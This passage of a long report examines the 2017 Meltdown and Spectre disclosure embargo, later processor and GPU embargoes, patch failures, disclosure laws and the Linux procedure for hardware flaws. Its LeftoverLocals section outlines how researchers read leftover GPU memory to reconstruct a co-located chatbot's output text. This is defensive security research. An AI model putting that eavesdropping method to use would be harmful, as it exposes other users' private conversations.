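Intel argued mainly that it told only companies that could help protect users. It also said it had followed accepted practice, citing CERT/CC's own guide to coordinated disclosure among other guidance. A spokeswoman made a similar point about guidelines that US-CERT supports, according to ITPro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*. Manion, whose team wrote the guide, replied in effect that it already allows for telling governments, and that the companies could have done so without new rules.

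Intel gave the House committee four more specific reasons.

Intel's first reason for not telling US-CERT was that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. That is weak evidence, since Arm told the Senate that it could not detect whether anyone had used them. The lack of known attacks is also a better reason for a long embargo than for excluding US-CERT, whose job includes preparing defenders before attacks start.

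Intel also judged the risk to critical infrastructure to be low, because an attacker has to run code on the target machine and the control systems in factories and power stations generally run only their own built-in programs. Manion partly agreed, saying that shared cloud machines faced the greatest risk and that operators of safety-critical systems shouldn't install the updates without significant testing. But the committee had asked about sectors "such as healthcare and energy", and Intel's answer dealt almost entirely with industrial control systems. Hospitals and utilities also run ordinary office computers and servers. The State Department does too, and Nextgov reported that a Microsoft patch crashed some of its older workstations.

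Third, Intel argued that telling the people who maintain such equipment, like telling other technology companies, would have added risk without speeding up the fixes. That is right about writing the fixes, since neither US-CERT nor a hospital was going to write microcode. But someone also has to find overlooked vendors, write clear advice and warn operators to set aside time for testing. Manion said that with advance notice CERT/CC would have suggested telling more hardware vendors, according to Defense One.

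Intel said that it had meant to brief governments before 9 January but that the early publication prevented it. Intel did not give a date for the briefings, but it had not held them by 3 January, so governments would have had at most six days' notice. Microsoft runs a programme that gives qualified governments five days' notice of disclosures. Manion observed that this would not have helped either, because the flaws became public six days early.

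An embargo that ends early takes the same number of days from everyone, so the parties with the shortest notice lose all of it.

| Party | Days of notice planned | Days received |
|---|---|---|
| Computer makers | 41 | 35 |
| FreeBSD | About 17 | About 11 |
| Governments that Intel meant to brief | 6 at most | 0 |
| Governments in Microsoft's programme | 5 | 0 |

*Effect of ending the embargo six days early*

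Intel's plan therefore depended on the secret lasting almost exactly as long as intended, even though Intel had justified telling few people by arguing that such secrets tend to get out.

Other vendors raised the question of fairness. A government can be both a customer and a regulator, so a company that briefs one has to explain why it didn't brief the rest. Kim told the senators that Arm had not informed officials because the complexity of the flaws made this a "very, very unprecedented event", according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). The novelty of the flaws would seem to be a reason to ask an experienced coordinator for help. Manion said he was "stumped" that the companies had not informed the government promptly, as they had in the past.

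### Manion's testimony

Manion gave the most detailed account of what the companies should have done differently. He had a stake in the matter, as his centre works for the US government and the companies had bypassed it.

He began by calling the process "reasonably successful". Competitors had cooperated, and the large software and service companies had protected many users at once. He thought they followed current practice but put too much weight on preventing premature disclosure, which hurt the people who defend critical infrastructure and public safety. He called disclosure between one researcher and one vendor "largely a solved problem", but considered multi-party disclosure unsolved.

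Manion's three tiers of notification follow the supply chain. The first tier is the original makers of the flawed component, the second is downstream vendors, and the third is service providers and infrastructure bodies, which coordinators rarely need to tell. The third tier also includes the companies that keep the internet running well enough to distribute patches, and response teams when a flaw affects them acutely. Manion allowed one exception to this order. If an original maker's policy does not allow a long embargo, a coordinator can move it to the second tier and notify it only shortly before publication.

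US-CERT and CERT/CC were among those not told in advance. The big cloud companies got early notice in 2017, partly because they could write fixes. Nobody whose main task was to warn or advise others was told early.

Processors fit this scheme poorly because their supply chain is both vertical and horizontal. Manion calls a chain vertical when one vendor writes a fix that many others have to pass on, as with Intel's microcode, and horizontal when many vendors each have to write their own, as the makers of operating systems did for Meltdown. The first vendor in a vertical chain usually wants to publish as soon as its fix is ready, which leaves users of downstream products exposed. In a horizontal chain, vendors that finish early wait for the slower ones.

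He therefore advised shorter embargoes for cases that involve more organisations. The earlier toy formula supports this advice, since a group twice as large can keep the secret for only half as long at the same risk. In 2017, however, the fixes took months to write, which made a short embargo difficult. Intel's two stages of notification were one way to handle this, so the disagreement is about who should have joined at the second stage.

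Telling US-CERT and CERT/CC would have added little risk of a leak. With the monthly leak chance of 0.5 per cent used earlier, telling them at the same time as the computer makers would have lowered the 53 per cent chance of keeping the secret by less than one percentage point. Telling them in June 2017 would have lowered it by about three points. These estimates probably overstate the risk, as Manion said he knew of no leak or premature disclosure by US-CERT or its two sister organisations in DHS.

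His record of leaks addresses only part of the worry about governments, however, because it would not include an agency that quietly used a flaw for spying. Manion recognised this when he suggested that vendors inform governments that they trust to keep the embargo and to use the information only for defence, though the second condition is much harder to check than the first.

He doubted that a single global coordinator could handle nearly every multi-party case, because the work would not scale. He suggested a more formal network of existing coordinators, or a group of national response teams that agree to common rules on secrecy. Government involvement might deter vendors, so he also mentioned charities or companies independent of any one government. None of these would settle which governments a vendor should trust, but a network would spare each vendor from negotiating with every government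 during an emergency.

### Patches "in place"

The lawmakers also objected to Intel's wording. Intel had told the House committee that mitigations were already "available and in place" when the news came out. In their July letter to CERT/CC, Walden and Thune wrote that an available patch is not in place until somebody has installed it. Companies outside the core group still needed time to test and install the fixes. Failing to give them notice could "significantly increase the risks", the two chairmen wrote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018).

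The committees wanted disclosure to wait until those affected could apply patches. In its reply of 26 July, part of which appears in its guide, CERT/CC accepted the distinction but disagreed that disclosure should wait. In its experience nobody can privately notify everyone affected, so publication is usually the best way to reach them. Publication would never happen if it had to wait for every user to install a patch, because some never hear of it, some never receive it through a long supply chain, and some decide not to install it.

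The guide recommends a head start, where practical, for operators of services such as water, power and hospitals, who often have to do extra testing before installing a patch. This is narrower than what the committees wanted, but it would have changed the outcome in 2017, when infrastructure operators got no head start.

Congress did not legislate on disclosure. Thune told reporters that he would prefer a solution without a mandate, and the law firm Wiley Rein called such legislation "far from imminent" in Wiley Connect's *Senate Committee Probes Vulnerability Disclosure, Eyes Supply Chain Risk*. Senator Cory Gardner wanted to use the government's purchasing power and cited his bill on security standards for connected devices the government buys. A version of that bill became law in 2020. Companies changed their behaviour without a law. Thune noted that several had told the government about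 new variants more than a month before the variants became public in May 2018.

### Laws that now require notice

In 2017 companies could choose whether to tell a government. China and the European Union have since limited that choice in quite different ways.

China's Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, which took effect on 1 September 2021, apply to companies in China that supply hardware or software. A supplier that finds or learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, even if nobody has exploited the flaw and no fix exists. The report must include the affected versions, technical characteristics and likely harm. The ministry passes the reports to the national computer emergency centre and to an information centre under the police ministry.

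The EU's Cyber Resilience Act came into force in 2024, and its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must report a flaw in its product when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. The report goes to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| | China's 2021 rule | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Learning of a flaw in one's own product | Learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it |
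| Deadline | Two days | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |
| Who receives the report | The industry ministry, which shares it | A national response team and ENISA |
| Effect on the 2017 embargo | Reports from Chinese suppliers | None, without evidence of an attack |

*Reporting duties for product flaws*

The European duty would not have applied to Meltdown, because nobody knew of any attacks. It does not affect most embargoes until somebody sees the flaw being exploited, and by then secrecy protects users much less. The national team that receives a report normally shares it with its counterparts in countries where the product is sold, but it can delay this, for example during a coordinated disclosure. Dozens of security experts warned in 2023, when the law was still a draft, that collecting reports of unpatched flaws would create a tempting target for spies. Their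 concern has some merit, though the Act covers far fewer flaws than the Chinese rule does.

If the Chinese rule had applied in 2017, Lenovo would have had to report the flaw by 1 December, 33 days before Google published, assuming it learned of the flaw from Intel's memo of 29 November. If Arm told a Chinese chip designer in June, the ministry would have known more than 200 days before Google published. A nondisclosure agreement would not have overridden the law. The senators had to guess whether Beijing knew in 2017, but they could assume it knew in a similar case today.

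The ministry also seems to expect more than the regulations require. They only encourage people who find flaws in other companies' products to report them to the state. But when Alibaba's cloud division found the Log4j flaw in 2021 and told the software's developers first, the ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with it for six months, according to Chinese press reports.

Another provision forbids giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A researcher in China who found a flaw like Meltdown could tell Intel, but not CERT/CC, and could tell the developers of an affected operating system abroad only if it also counted as a flaw in their product. Multi-party disclosure would then depend entirely on Intel telling everyone else, as it did in 2017.

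A chip maker now has to assume that a flaw it reveals to a Chinese supplier will reach the Chinese government two days later. It could tell such suppliers late, as Manion suggests for vendors that cannot keep a long embargo, but then their customers around the world would get fixes late too. If it tells them early, it has little reason to keep the secret from American, European or Japanese response teams, and should brief those teams no later than it briefs the first company with a duty to report.

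In August 2025 Microsoft said its early-warning programme would no longer give working attack code to security firms in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government. Those firms would instead get a written description at the same time as the patch.

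## The faulty patches of January 2018

Several of the fixes that companies had prepared in secret caused new problems. Some computers restarted without warning and others would not start at all. One Windows patch introduced a worse vulnerability than Meltdown, and Microsoft did not fully fix it until 29 March.

### Intel's microcode

To block variant 2 of Spectre, Intel's microcode gave processors new instructions that let an operating system restrict how the chip predicts jumps. Intel (2018) said on 4 January that its updates made computers "immune from both exploits". It expected the updates to cover more than 90 per cent of the processors it had introduced in the past five years by the end of the next week.

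On 11 January Navin Shenoy, who ran Intel's data centre business, wrote that a few customers with Haswell and Broadwell chips, two older generations, had seen more frequent restarts after the update. He still advised users to install the updates they were offered. By 17 January Intel had reproduced the fault and found similar behaviour on four more generations, including newer ones.

Fortune's *Intel Says the Patch Designed to Fix Flawed Chips Is Faulty* (2018) reported that on 22 January Intel told computer makers, cloud providers and users to stop installing the microcode. Intel had found the cause of the fault on Haswell and Broadwell chips, according to its statement in Firmware Security's *Intel* (2018). Three days later it warned investors that fixes for security flaws might cause "data loss or corruption". Dell and HP withdrew Intel's microcode from their own updates, Tung noted.

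Over the following weekend Microsoft issued an update that switched off the variant 2 protection in Windows. Fortune (2018) described Microsoft as going to "unusual length" in citing Intel's own warning to investors. Microsoft offered the update to anyone with the faulty microcode and advised them to switch the protection back on once Intel had solved the problem. Until then, those users had no working defence in Windows against an attack Google had described in detail on 3 January.

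Intel had begun sending out a replacement for testing on 20 January. Intel's February guidance (2018) sorted the new versions by stage. Customers received beta versions under a nondisclosure agreement and sent back their findings before Intel approved a version for general use. Microsoft first offered the approved microcode for some computers with Skylake chips, according to its *Update on Spectre and Meltdown security updates for Windows devices*. On 13 March Microsoft (2018) greatly expanded the list.

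### AMD computers that would not start

The Windows update of 3 January left some computers with older AMD processors unable to start. On 9 January Microsoft stopped sending the update to the affected machines. It said that some AMD chipsets did not match the technical documentation AMD had given it, according to Fortune (2018). Microsoft then released a repair for Windows 10 in that month's updates and later resumed updates for all AMD machines.

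The pause also delayed 33 fixes for other flaws on the affected machines, although AMD's chips did not need the Meltdown fix. Microsoft ships its Windows fixes as a single package, so a problem with one can block the rest, as the security company Rapid7 (2018) pointed out.

### Antivirus programs

Some antivirus programs accessed Windows kernel memory in ways that Microsoft does not support. With the January update installed, this could crash the computer and leave it unable to start. Microsoft (2018) discovered the problem in testing, so it offered the update only to computers on which the antivirus program had confirmed its compatibility by setting an entry in the Windows registry, the system's database of settings.

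The registry requirement prevented crashes but left some computers unpatched. On Windows 8.1 and earlier, a computer without the registry entry received neither the January update nor any later security update. Computers with no antivirus program lacked the entry, and Windows 7 did not come with one. Their owners had to install an antivirus program or add the entry by hand. Microsoft dropped the requirement for Windows 10 on 13 March and for Windows 7 and 8.1 on 10 April.

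The Russian company Kaspersky Lab was among the antivirus makers with advance notice. It released a compatibility fix on 18 December and an update that set the registry entry on 28 December, and it planned to finish the remaining work before 9 January. It released the compatible version of its main business program on 5 January, before the agreed date but two days after Microsoft's early release (Kaspersky, 2018). Tung reported that many other antivirus makers were not ready either.

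### The Windows 7 patch

Microsoft's *KVA Shadow* (2018) describes the Windows version of page table isolation. The patch that introduced it on 64-bit Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 set one permission bit incorrectly.

That bit normally keeps ordinary programs out of the kernel's memory. According to The Register's *Microsoft's Windows 7 Meltdown fixes from January, February made PCs MORE INSECURE* (2018), the patch set it to allow them access in the entry for the top-level page table itself. That table is always at the same address on these systems, so any program could find it, add entries that pointed to any part of the computer's memory, and read or change whatever was there.

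Meltdown only lets an attacker read memory, and only by timing the cache. With the faulty patch, a program could read and write memory normally, and it could make itself administrator by changing the kernel's data. Installing the January patch therefore left a machine more vulnerable to hostile programs than leaving it unpatched.

Ulf Frisk, a security researcher, found the mistake shortly after Microsoft's update of 13 March seemed to have corrected it, and published his findings on 27 March. Two days later, Microsoft released another update that fully fixed the flaw, now numbered CVE-2018-1038 (Zeus News, 2018). The hole had by then been open for 85 days. Dormann (2018) noted in *Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 x64 fail to protect kernel* that working attack code was already public. Some administrators had reason to delay the March update too, because it erased the network settings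 of certain machines.

Linux users also had trouble. Canonical had to replace its first fix for Ubuntu 16.04 after users found their systems no longer started, according to King's University College's *Spectre and Meltdown CPU Patches*. In his Senate evidence, Manion also listed Lenovo computers running SUSE that could stop working and a secure remote connection program that would not connect.

### How much the fixes slowed computers

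Even fixes that worked properly slowed computers. Intel tested servers with its latest Skylake chips in January. Later in 2018, Prout, Arcand and colleagues tested older Haswell servers in a supercomputer at MIT Lincoln Laboratory (*Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown*).

| Test | Slowdown | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Standard calculation, memory and Java tests | 0–2% | Intel |
| Simulated trades at a brokerage firm | 4% | Intel |
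| Storage, 70% reads and 30% writes | 2% | Intel |
| Storage, writes only | 18% | Intel |
| Storage over a network, using one processor core | Up to 25% | Intel |
| Opening 1,000 network connections and sending one byte on each | About 15% | Prout and colleagues |
| Writing a 10-megabyte file to a local disk, one byte at a time | About 50% | Prout and colleagues |
| Blurring an image with 16 parallel processes | 21% | Prout and colleagues |
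| Training a small neural network to read handwritten digits | 16% | Prout and colleagues |

*Measured slowdowns with the fixes installed; the Lincoln Laboratory figures are for the standard Linux kernel*

Programs that often call the kernel slowed down the most, as expected with page table isolation. Prout and colleagues chose the one-byte tests as worst cases, since well-written programs send and save data in larger pieces. But they added that their laboratory runs a lot of unoptimised code.

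The last two results are more surprising, because those programs rarely call the kernel. The researchers traced most of the slowdown to the microcode. With the new microcode installed and every software protection switched off, the image test was still 19 per cent slower and the neural network 15 per cent slower. An owner who decided that a closed system did not need protection could not get the lost speed back without giving up later microcode. Intel reported much smaller slowdowns for calculation, but it used a different chip and different tests, so its figures don't contradict these. Intel also chose what to publish and had an interest in reassuring its customers.

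The slowdowns came from the protection itself, not from the secrecy. Earlier notice would mainly have given customers time to buy more servers.

### What secrecy had to do with the faults

The embargo could have harmed the patches by ending six days early and cutting testing short, or by keeping the number of testers small for seven months. Some faults might have happened even without secrecy, because the work was hard.

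| Fault | Repaired | Days after 9 January | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD computers that would not start | January | 22 at most | Too little testing on older machines |
| Antivirus makers not ready | 13 March for Windows 10, 10 April for the rest | 63 and 91 | Lost days at first, then slow adaptation |
| Intel microcode | Replacement widely available on 13 March | 63 | Difficult work and late, limited testing |
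| Windows 7 patch | 29 March | 79 | An error that Microsoft's checks missed |

*The main faults, with a judgement of their causes*

Only the antivirus problem can be traced with any confidence to the days lost when the embargo ended early, and only in part. Kaspersky's calendar shows that it was preparing for 9 January, and Microsoft released its patches before then. But the restriction stayed in place for months after that date, so other antivirus makers would have been late anyway. The early release may also have kept Microsoft from running a last round of tests on AMD machines, but nobody has shown that it did.

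The microcode is the best evidence that the embargo involved too few testers. Even if the embargo had lasted as planned, computer makers would have had only 16 days with the microcode, over Christmas. Customers noticed the restarts it caused within about a week of publication. Occasional restarts are easy to miss on a few test machines, but a month of trials across thousands of servers at a few large cloud companies would probably have exposed them.

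Intel's repair also shows that a patch can be tested widely and kept confidential if testers get the code early enough. Intel gave beta versions of the replacement to computer makers and cloud providers under nondisclosure agreements and waited for their test results before releasing it.

However, the fault was also hard to repair. By mid-January the vulnerabilities were public, Intel's engineers were working around the clock and they could reproduce the fault, but most users still did not get approved microcode until March. If more companies had been brought in during 2017, they would have found the fault sooner, but only Intel could write the correction.

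The cause of the Windows 7 mistake is less clear. It lasted far too long for the six days lost to early disclosure to explain it, and a single wrong bit is not a deep technical problem. Reviewers outside Microsoft might have caught it, and Microsoft later offered rewards to outsiders who found weaknesses in this kind of fix, which it could not do during the embargo. But anyone could examine the patch from 3 January, and no outsider is known to have reported the mistake before Frisk did in March, so a few more testers in 2017 might well have missed it too.

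Several of the faults affected older products (Windows 7, early AMD processors and an Ubuntu release from 2016). The small group preparing the patches may have tested the newest versions first because it had limited time, but none of the companies has confirmed this.

On 31 January Intel wrote to the House committee that by early January the industry "was ready to release effective mitigations". The letter did not mention that nine days earlier Intel had told customers to stop installing its microcode. Manion told the Senate in July that many updates had caused serious side effects. He attributed these to the technical nature of the flaws, the complexity of processors and operating systems, and "in some cases the lack of lead time".

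The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Intel used "effective" narrowly. On 17 January it had acknowledged the restarts in the same sentence that called the microcode effective at blocking the attack. Its claim to the committee is true in that sense, and for most of the Meltdown patches it is also true in the ordinary sense. But it is misleading about variant 2, where many customers had to choose between an unstable computer and an unprotected one. Manion's account fits the dates better, though he did not say which faults he attributed to lack of time.

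### Whether anyone used the flaws

No public record shows an attack with Meltdown or Spectre before 3 January 2018, and there is little evidence of any in the weeks afterwards. As of 25 January, Microsoft knew of no report that anyone had used variant 2 against its customers. Tung's article that week linked to a warning that criminals had not yet exploited the flaws but were sending people fake patches that contained malware. In February SecurityWeek linked to its own report that malware exploiting the flaws had emerged. This does not show that anybody lost data, because the malware's authors may only have been testing the attack.

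These records are unreliable evidence of what happened, since even Arm could not detect whether anyone had used the flaws. An administrator might notice the many errors Meltdown caused, but Bosman's version avoided them. The companies reporting no attacks also had an interest in keeping customers calm.

The lack of reported attacks is better evidence that criminals did not exploit the flaws than that spies did not. Criminals who stole passwords on a large scale would have used them, and some victims would have traced the thefts back to the flaws. Criminals also had easier methods, such as the fake patches. An intelligence agency that read a few keys from a shared cloud machine could have kept it secret indefinitely.

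Microsoft nevertheless had to rely on this evidence when it let customers switch off the variant 2 protection. The decision was probably right, since the restarts were certain and could destroy data, while an attack through variant 2 took skill and preparation. By the available records, the faulty patches did more harm in January 2018 than the flaws did, although owners may never notice a stolen password as they would a computer that won't start.

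## Later processor embargoes, 2018 to 2026

On 3 January 2018, the day Meltdown and Spectre became public, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium reported another serious flaw to Intel. They named it Foreshadow, and Intel calls it L1 Terminal Fault. Chip makers have fixed many flaws under embargo since then. Most of the best-known embargoes lasted until the agreed date, but the one on Lazy FPU ended early, in June 2018.

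| Flaw | Reported | Published | Length | Coordinator | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown and Spectre | 1 June 2017 | 3 January 2018 | 216 days | Chip makers, with Google setting the date | No, it ended six days early |
| Foreshadow | 3 January 2018 | 14 August 2018 | 223 days | Intel | Yes |
| Microarchitectural Data Sampling | Before mid-May 2018 | 14 May 2019 | Over a year | Intel | Yes |
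| Downfall | August 2022 | August 2023 | Almost a year | Intel | Yes |
| LeftoverLocals | September 2023 | 16 January 2024 | About four months | CERT/CC | Yes |
| AMD microcode signatures | 25 September 2024 | 3 February 2025 | 131 days | AMD and Google | Partly, as the flaw's name got out 13 days early |
| VMScape | June 2025 | September 2025 | About three months | AMD and Intel | Yes |

*Embargoes on processor and graphics chip flaws, from first report to publication*

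Foreshadow worked because Intel's chips could use data from the cache nearest the processor core before they finished checking whether the program had permission to read it. This let a program read data belonging to other virtual machines and to enclaves, areas of memory meant to stay secret even from the operating system. A second team, spread across Israel, Australia and the United States, reported the same flaw 20 days after the first. The flaw still stayed secret for 223 days, one day longer than the companies had planned for Meltdown.

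Microarchitectural Data Sampling is a group of flaws that let a program read data passing through small buffers inside Intel's chips. Eleven universities and companies outside Intel share credit for finding them. If all eleven had known for a full year, the earlier toy formula, which assumes a 0.5 per cent chance of a leak per organisation each month, would give the secret a 52 per cent chance of surviving, not counting Intel's partners. The secret did survive, but one success at those odds is little evidence for or against the 0.5 per cent figure.

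Both embargoes held even though many researchers were looking for flaws of this kind and both flaws, like Meltdown, needed changes to the Linux kernel. The biggest change since Meltdown was probably that the kernel developers now wrote their patches in private, where outsiders could not read them.

The later embargoes varied widely in length. Daniel Moghimi discovered Downfall, which exposed the contents of a processor's registers through an Intel instruction that collects scattered data. Researchers at ETH Zurich found VMScape, which let a cloud customer's virtual machine read memory belonging to the software that runs it. The flaws with the three longest embargoes in the table all needed new microcode from Intel, whereas Linux developers could block VMScape in software.

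These cases can't show how often embargoes fail, because people write at length about embargoes that break, while one that holds may leave only a date in a security notice. In 2018 Lutomirski mentioned an embargo that held, on a flaw in Intel and AMD chips that barely affected Linux. He wrote that Microsoft coordinated the response "remarkably well", and the flaw got little press.

### The Linux procedure for hardware flaws

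Kernel developers first tried to work in private on a large scale when fixing Foreshadow. Intel told them fairly early and let everyone involved talk to one another, which it had not done in 2017, but they had no secure way to do so. According to Gleixner, the existing software for encrypted mailing lists broke on three out of ten emails, so he wrote his own in a few days. It decrypts each message and re-encrypts it separately for every subscriber. After 18 months it had handled more than 3,500 incoming emails.

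Confidentiality agreements were harder to deal with, and the developers argued about them in September 2018, in the same email discussion as Lutomirski's complaint. James Bottomley suspected that company lawyers had excluded kernel developers in 2017 because no agreement covered them, and that a ready-made one might have got them in sooner. Torvalds replied that he never signs such agreements. He had once been unable to sign one about an Intel flaw because he worked for a competitor, and found that this spared him legal worries when details leaked. Lutomirski wanted "the opposite of an NDA", meaning written permission for the relevant people to talk to one another, with an end date and a right for developers to refuse an extension.

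Kroah-Hartman posted a formal procedure for review in July 2019, and Gleixner (2019) introduced it in *Embargoed hardware security issues*. Lawyers from almost all the companies involved in open-source software had already reviewed it. Gleixner quotes someone at a hardware company whose manager "doesn't want to bet his job on the list keeping things secret", and replies that the company itself had leaked repeatedly while the kernel's security team never had. This is the developers' own account, but nobody has traced the end of the 2017 embargo to that team.

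The current version is the Linux kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues*. Its main rules match the complaints of 2018 closely.

| Complaint | Rule |
|---|---|
| Maintainers heard late, and companies had no obvious person to tell | Three named officers receive reports at a dedicated address |
| Lawyers wanted confidentiality agreements that the community could not sign | Developers pledge secrecy under a memorandum, and anyone who breaks it loses access to this flaw and all later ones |
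| Distributors who knew of the flaws could not compare notes | Each flaw gets one encrypted mailing list, and the reporter should list every organisation that knows |
| Bringing in another expert took long arguments | The reporter has five working days to object, and silence counts as consent |
| Companies kept developers waiting on dates they had not chosen | An embargo should last only as long as the fixes need, without extensions for conference talks or other non-technical reasons |

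*The Linux rules for hardware flaws and the complaints they answer*

The three officers are Torvalds, Kroah-Hartman and Gleixner. They all work for the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, so chip makers don't have to share secrets with a competitor's employee. Other organisations have "ambassadors" who explain the procedure to their colleagues. Debian, which Intel kept out of the 2017 embargo, now has one. AMD's ambassador is Tom Lendacky, whose email helped to end that embargo. None of the BSDs has an ambassador, and the procedure doesn't require chip makers to tell them about flaws.

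The rule on length is the weakest. It sets no maximum and gives developers no right to refuse an extension, although Lutomirski had asked for one. The companies could have complied with this rule in 2017, since they said the fixes needed the extra time. Gleixner wanted early notice even when the disclosure date was far off. In the 2018 discussion that Lutomirski had joined, Gleixner wrote that he would rather keep a finished fix in a hidden repository for a month or two than rush when an embargo broke early.

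Secrecy also makes testing harder. The automated services that test Linux patches publish what they find, and Gleixner noted in 2018 that they could not handle embargoed code. Torvalds complained that the fixes of that summer had caused several "nasty regressions", or new faults, in older versions of Linux. Developers had copied the fixes into those versions but missed earlier clean-up patches that the fixes relied on. Jiri Kosina pointed out that copying fixes to older versions had always been painful, so secrecy was not the only cause.

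The developers tightened the rules in October 2023 with an amendment, *Clarify prenotifaction*, which bans discussion outside the list and the use of shared computers such as an employer's test machines. It also says that fixes are released to everyone at the same time, without advance notice.

Some companies did not accept this. Kroah-Hartman (2024), in *add a section documenting the "early access" process*, accused many of them of trying to get round the procedure by "lies, subterfuge, and other side channels". His amendment lets the maker of the flawed chip pass patches to its own teams and business partners for testing, provided it takes responsibility for any resulting leak. This should bring in more testers, which the January 2018 microcode badly needed. It also lets the chip maker choose which cloud companies and distributors get the code early, a practice small hosting companies objected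 to in 2018.

### LeftoverLocals

LeftoverLocals is a flaw in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation for AI models. Programs on a GPU take turns using small areas of fast storage called local memory. Some chips did not clear this memory between programs, so each program could read data left by the previous one.

Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, describe how they tested for this at the security company Trail of Bits. One program filled local memory with the number 123. Another, less than ten lines long, copied out the contents of local memory without writing anything there first. They tested 11 devices from seven makers and recovered the number on chips from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. A large AMD card leaked about five megabytes per run.

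They then used the flaw to eavesdrop on a chatbot running on the same machine. A language model produces each piece of text through a long series of multiplications with fixed numbers called weights. The attacker first collects around 80 megabytes of leftover weights, enough to recognise a publicly available model and download a copy. The attacker then waits for the last multiplication, whose four-kilobyte input fits entirely in local memory. Repeating that multiplication with the downloaded weights gives the same piece of text the victim sees. To simplify the demonstration, the researchers had replaced the chatbot's own code for this step with a more standard version. The copied text had a few errors, such as "Facebook" in place of another company's name.

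Trail of Bits reported the finding to CERT/CC, which the companies had left out of the 2017 embargo, and CERT/CC brought in seven makers. The new embargo lasted about four months and was not broken.

| Maker | Position on 1 February 2024, two weeks after publication |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, Arm | Said their chips did not have the flaw |
| Intel | No reply, but tests on two of its chips found no leak |
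| Imagination | Gave customers a fix in December 2023 |
| Qualcomm | Had fixed some devices |
| Apple | Had fixed its newest chips, but a laptop with an M2 chip still leaked |
| AMD | Still working on a mitigation |

*What the GPU makers had done, from Sorensen and Khlaaf*

CERT/CC tried several times to reach Apple, which first replied on 13 January, three days before publication. Apple seems to have been working on the problem anyway, as the researchers had found on 10 January that an older iPad no longer leaked. Nobody else could plan around Apple's fixes while it stayed silent, and a coordinator like CERT/CC cannot force a company to answer.

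The flaw also stayed secret after some fixes were released. Imagination's customers received fixes weeks before publication, and Qualcomm's went to a public Linux mailing list on about 11 January. Unlike the Meltdown patches, these were changes to drivers and firmware, and firmware usually comes as machine code that few people try to read. GPU leaks also attracted far less attention than the kernel patches for Intel processors had in December 2017.

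The embargo held until the agreed date, but users were still at risk then because AMD had no fix and Apple had only a partial one. Publishing was still defensible because an attacker had to be running a program on the same machine, and most cloud companies probably didn't share one GPU between customers. GPU programmers could also protect themselves by clearing local memory at the end of each program, though the researchers conceded that many users would find this difficult.

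### AMD's microcode signatures

A processor should accept a microcode update only if the processor's maker has signed it. To check the signature, AMD's chips reduced the update and AMD's public key to short fingerprints. A secure fingerprint function makes it impractical to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. AMD instead used CMAC, which lets people who share a secret key check that nobody has altered a message. Anyone who has that key can construct a different input with the same fingerprint.

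All chips in AMD's Zen family needed the same key, so extracting it from one chip would expose the others. Google's researchers found that the key in an early Zen chip was an example from a US government standard, and that AMD had kept using it until at least the fourth generation. This let them write microcode that the chips accepted as AMD's own.

On 25 September 2024, Google told AMD about a flaw in its microcode signature verification, and AMD sent its customers a fix on 17 December, according to Google's dates as quoted in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025). SecurityWeek reported that computer makers then had to build the fix into their own updates to the BIOS, the software that starts a computer.

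The computer maker Asus revealed an AMD flaw early by naming it in the notes for a test version of the BIOS for one of its gaming motherboards. On 21 January 2025 Ormandy (2025), who is also named in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, told a public security list that a manufacturer seemed to have leaked the patch, and posted a screenshot. Asus deleted the mention within a day or so. AMD then confirmed the flaw, according to TechRadar's *AMD confirms processor security flaws after Asus patch slips out early*. Ormandy, who worked at Google, complained that AMD had been "really excruciating to deal with" and that he was seeing the patch for the first time.

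Google still waited until 3 February to publish, although in January 2018 it had published the day after The Register's article. The Asus notes revealed the flaw's name and a patch in machine code, but no method of attack. People on a hardware forum were already discussing how to extract the microcode, and they knew from the name which part of it to study. But an attacker also needed administrator rights on the machine, according to TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*. The flaw mattered most to customers of "confidential computing" services, which are meant to keep their data secret even from the cloud company that owns the machine.

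Google described the flaw in outline on 3 February and released the full method and its tools on 5 March, which gave customers 30 more days to install the fix. It could not have staged the Meltdown disclosure this way, because outsiders had already described most of that attack by 3 January 2018.

In 2017 none of the known clues came from a computer maker, but in 2025 Asus gave the flaw away 35 days after AMD sent out the fix. Intel had also given computer makers 35 days' notice before Meltdown became public, so its worry about telling them had some basis. AMD could not have left them out, because they had to deliver the fix. It could have shortened the 48 days between sending out the fix and publishing, or agreed with them on neutral wording for release notes. AMD may have agreed on such wording, and a careless employee may have ignored it.

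### What the FIRST guidelines changed

FIRST, the forum of security response teams, had started work on multi-party disclosure before Meltdown. Its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination*, a 2016 draft for public comment, was available to the companies that ran the 2017 embargo and already covered cases in which information came out before a fix was ready.

The spring 2020 version of FIRST's guidance added advice on embargoes, clearer communication and "safe harbour" clauses, in which a company promises not to sue researchers who report flaws in good faith. PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses* reported that the earlier guidance had mostly dealt with one finder and one vendor, though the 2016 draft clearly covered cases with more parties. Art Manion told PortSwigger that disclosure practices had to change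 because software increasingly depends on long supply chains.

FIRST now recommends that organisations build relationships before they need them, keep communication clear and consistent, maintain trust, limit the exposure of those at risk, react quickly to early disclosure and use a coordinator where appropriate. The companies neglected several of these in 2017, especially communication and the use of a coordinator.

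The guidelines are voluntary, so their effect is hard to judge. LeftoverLocals followed the advice about coordinators, but Apple could ignore the coordinator without penalty. For hardware flaws in Linux, Gleixner's procedure probably had more effect, because a developer who breaks its rules loses access to later embargoes.

### Whether vendors should set the date

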